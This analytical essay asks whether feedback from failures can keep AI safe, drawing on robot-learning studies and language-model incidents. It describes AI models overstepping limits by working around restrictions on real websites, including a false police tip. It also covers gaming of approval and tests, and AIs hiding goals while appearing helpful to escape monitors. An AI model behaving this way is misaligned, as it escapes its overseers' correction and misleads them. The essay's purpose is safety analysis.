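Byrnes's review of the debate focuses on AIs that learn without new data from people. Scientists make progress by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. An AI that could do all three could go far beyond its training data. Its discoveries would also give it options that nobody had trained it to handle, just as people created contraception and then had to decide how to use it. The AI would cause this distribution shift itself, and the shift would continue for as long as the AI kept learning.

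Pope answers that such an AI has to be better at recognising good results than at producing them, or it can't tell which of its own attempts to learn from. This requirement has held robots back, since automatic detectors are often wrong about whether an attempt succeeded. Byrnes thinks Pope underestimates how far judgment can improve. Mathematicians, for example, became better at recognising promising ideas long before they had software to check their proofs.

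Some commenters on Pope's essay doubt that this kind of learning would produce a sudden leap. One gives an example in which an AI needs an hour to design an experiment with a 75 percent chance of success, while a person needs a week to design one with a 50 percent chance. If each experiment then takes three weeks to run, the AI is only about twice as productive. Robots face similar delays, because folding a shirt takes time however quickly a computer can learn from it. The example is less reassuring for work an AI can do entirely on a computer.

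Byrnes is mostly pessimistic but attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. The robot experiments were closely supervised, since people usually watched the robots or labelled their attempts.

Continual learning also weakens the case for testing. Belrose and Pope rely on experiments with an AI that developers can restore to the same state each time. Byrnes points out that if an AI learns as it works, even reading the newspaper changes it, and earlier tests may no longer apply. Fleet learning already has this problem on a small scale, because the fastest systems deploy new versions before anyone can test them thoroughly.

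A company can freeze one version, test it and release only that version. This is a good answer for a laundry robot, which can fold shirts all week without learning anything new. It is less convincing for the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind, which could not solve a hard problem without changing its weights. Byrnes concedes that many of Belrose and Pope's claims seem plausible if future AI is trained much as language models were in 2023. A commenter in a discussion of Byrnes's essay focuses on ability instead, and is very optimistic about language models that are not much smarter than the smartest people but worried about much smarter systems.

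### Five conditions

Feedback can prevent serious harm only if five conditions hold. Someone has to notice the failure or a milder form of it. People have to survive it and still be able to respond. Engineers have to be able to correct its cause through training. The correction has to work in situations other than the ones that prompted it, and it has to arrive before many more people are exposed to the danger.

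Feedback corrects a failure only when all five conditions hold, so a single condition that rarely holds would leave most failures uncorrected. Even if each held in 90 percent of the cases that met the earlier ones, feedback would correct only 59 percent of failures (0.9⁵). Other safeguards, such as force limits, would have to handle the rest.

Robot operators and automatic detectors notice many failures that leave something visibly out of place, such as a dropped lid. They are much worse at noticing failures when success depends on contact that a camera can't see. The robot studies can't show how many failures went unnoticed. Their attempts last minutes, so the studies provide no evidence about harm that builds up over years.

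Failures in these experiments were almost certain to be survivable. A robot that crumpled a shirt or jammed a plug could try again after a person or another program reset the scene, and the researchers chose tasks partly for that reason. None of the experiments involved the kind of failure that concerns Yudkowsky, which is one that could stop people from making the next correction.

The evidence that engineers can train a policy on a known cause of failure is strong, but it comes from problems like the shirt collar, which they had already identified and could reproduce. Some failures have causes outside the policy that more practice would not correct, such as wrong success labels or the remote assistant who misled a Waymo car in Austin.

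How far a correction generalises depends on what counts as similar. Pope expects training on an action in one situation to make similar actions more likely in similar situations. Practice with water bottles helped Humanoid's robots more with snack cans than with soft bags, which roughly fits this expectation. The robot studies tested whether such skills carry over but not whether caution does, so a robot that has learned not to drop wine glasses may be no more careful with a kettle of boiling water.

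Fleets may correct failures more slowly than their fast updates suggest. A new policy can reach every robot within minutes, but finding the cause of a failure and preparing a fix can take weeks, as it did for Waymo's school-bus problem, and a large fleet may keep failing in the meantime. Factories limit how quickly a robot fleet can grow, which gives engineers some time. Developers can copy software much faster than factories can build robots, so robot fleets provide little evidence about how well corrections would keep up with an AI that spread within days.

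### Clumsy failures and skilled ones

In nearly all the failures in the robot experiments, the robot lacked the skill to do its task, such as folding a shirt, inserting a plug or packing a phone. Such failures tend to be easy to recognise because the job remains undone. Improving the robot's skill also removes them, which serves both the company's commercial interests and public safety.

A skilled system with the wrong goal may complete every visible part of its job and still cause harm through something nobody measures. More skill would make it better at pursuing that goal and perhaps harder to catch.

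The warning signals that robot engineers use would mostly miss such a system, because they measure difficulty. Operators and UniIntervene react to stalled progress, and Fleet-DAgger reacts to disagreement between a robot's networks. A robot that hides a sleeve quickly and confidently would trigger none of them.

Good performance can't establish an AI's motives either. Christiano notes that beyond some level of ability, AIs with very different motivations would all do well in training, because doing well would preserve their influence. Suppose one AI wants to help its users and another wants to gain their trust so that it can later ignore them. Both would give helpful answers for now, so feedback would reward them equally.

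Belrose and Pope reply most directly, claiming that gradient descent would dismantle a secret plan. This would be reassuring if hidden aims always used capacity that training could put to better use. Byrnes doubts that this holds for every kind of AI, because a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. He suspects this is because brains adjust desires through temporal-difference learning, in which each value estimate learns from the next one, and he considers this method cruder than gradient descent. Robot systems such as HIL-SERL train their Q-functions in a similar way, though still with gradient descent. None of the robot studies tested for hidden aims, and a policy that only inserts memory modules has little opportunity to form any.

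Robots can skilfully do the wrong thing without having a secret plan. OpenAI's simulated hand learned to hover in front of an object, so that it appeared to be holding the object, because this earned approval. Researchers noticed because the trick was crude and they could look from another angle. That gives some hope that early cases will be easy to spot, but it doesn't show that later ones will be.

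### What language models add

Competent misbehaviour is easier to observe in language models than in robots, because language models act in far more varied situations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

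The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. The failure was therefore survivable and could serve as a useful early warning. But the company took about two months to detect and report it, even though it happened in the company's own tests or internal work. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's ban on freeway driving, this limited the danger without showing that anyone had corrected the behaviour.

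*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether such corrections generalise, using older Claude models and a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training the models on cases like those in the test improved their test scores, but they did no better on separate audits of their behaviour. Anyone looking only at the test scores would have had reason to think the problem was solved.

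Other training carried over much better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the fictional test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma itself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well, and on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, also helped.

This supports the idea that developers can correct an AI's conduct in situations its training did not cover. It gives less support to the simplest form of the feedback argument, in which developers collect the failures and train on more cases like them. Kutasov and colleagues got broader improvement from material that did not resemble the failures, and they needed a separate audit to tell the two kinds of training apart.
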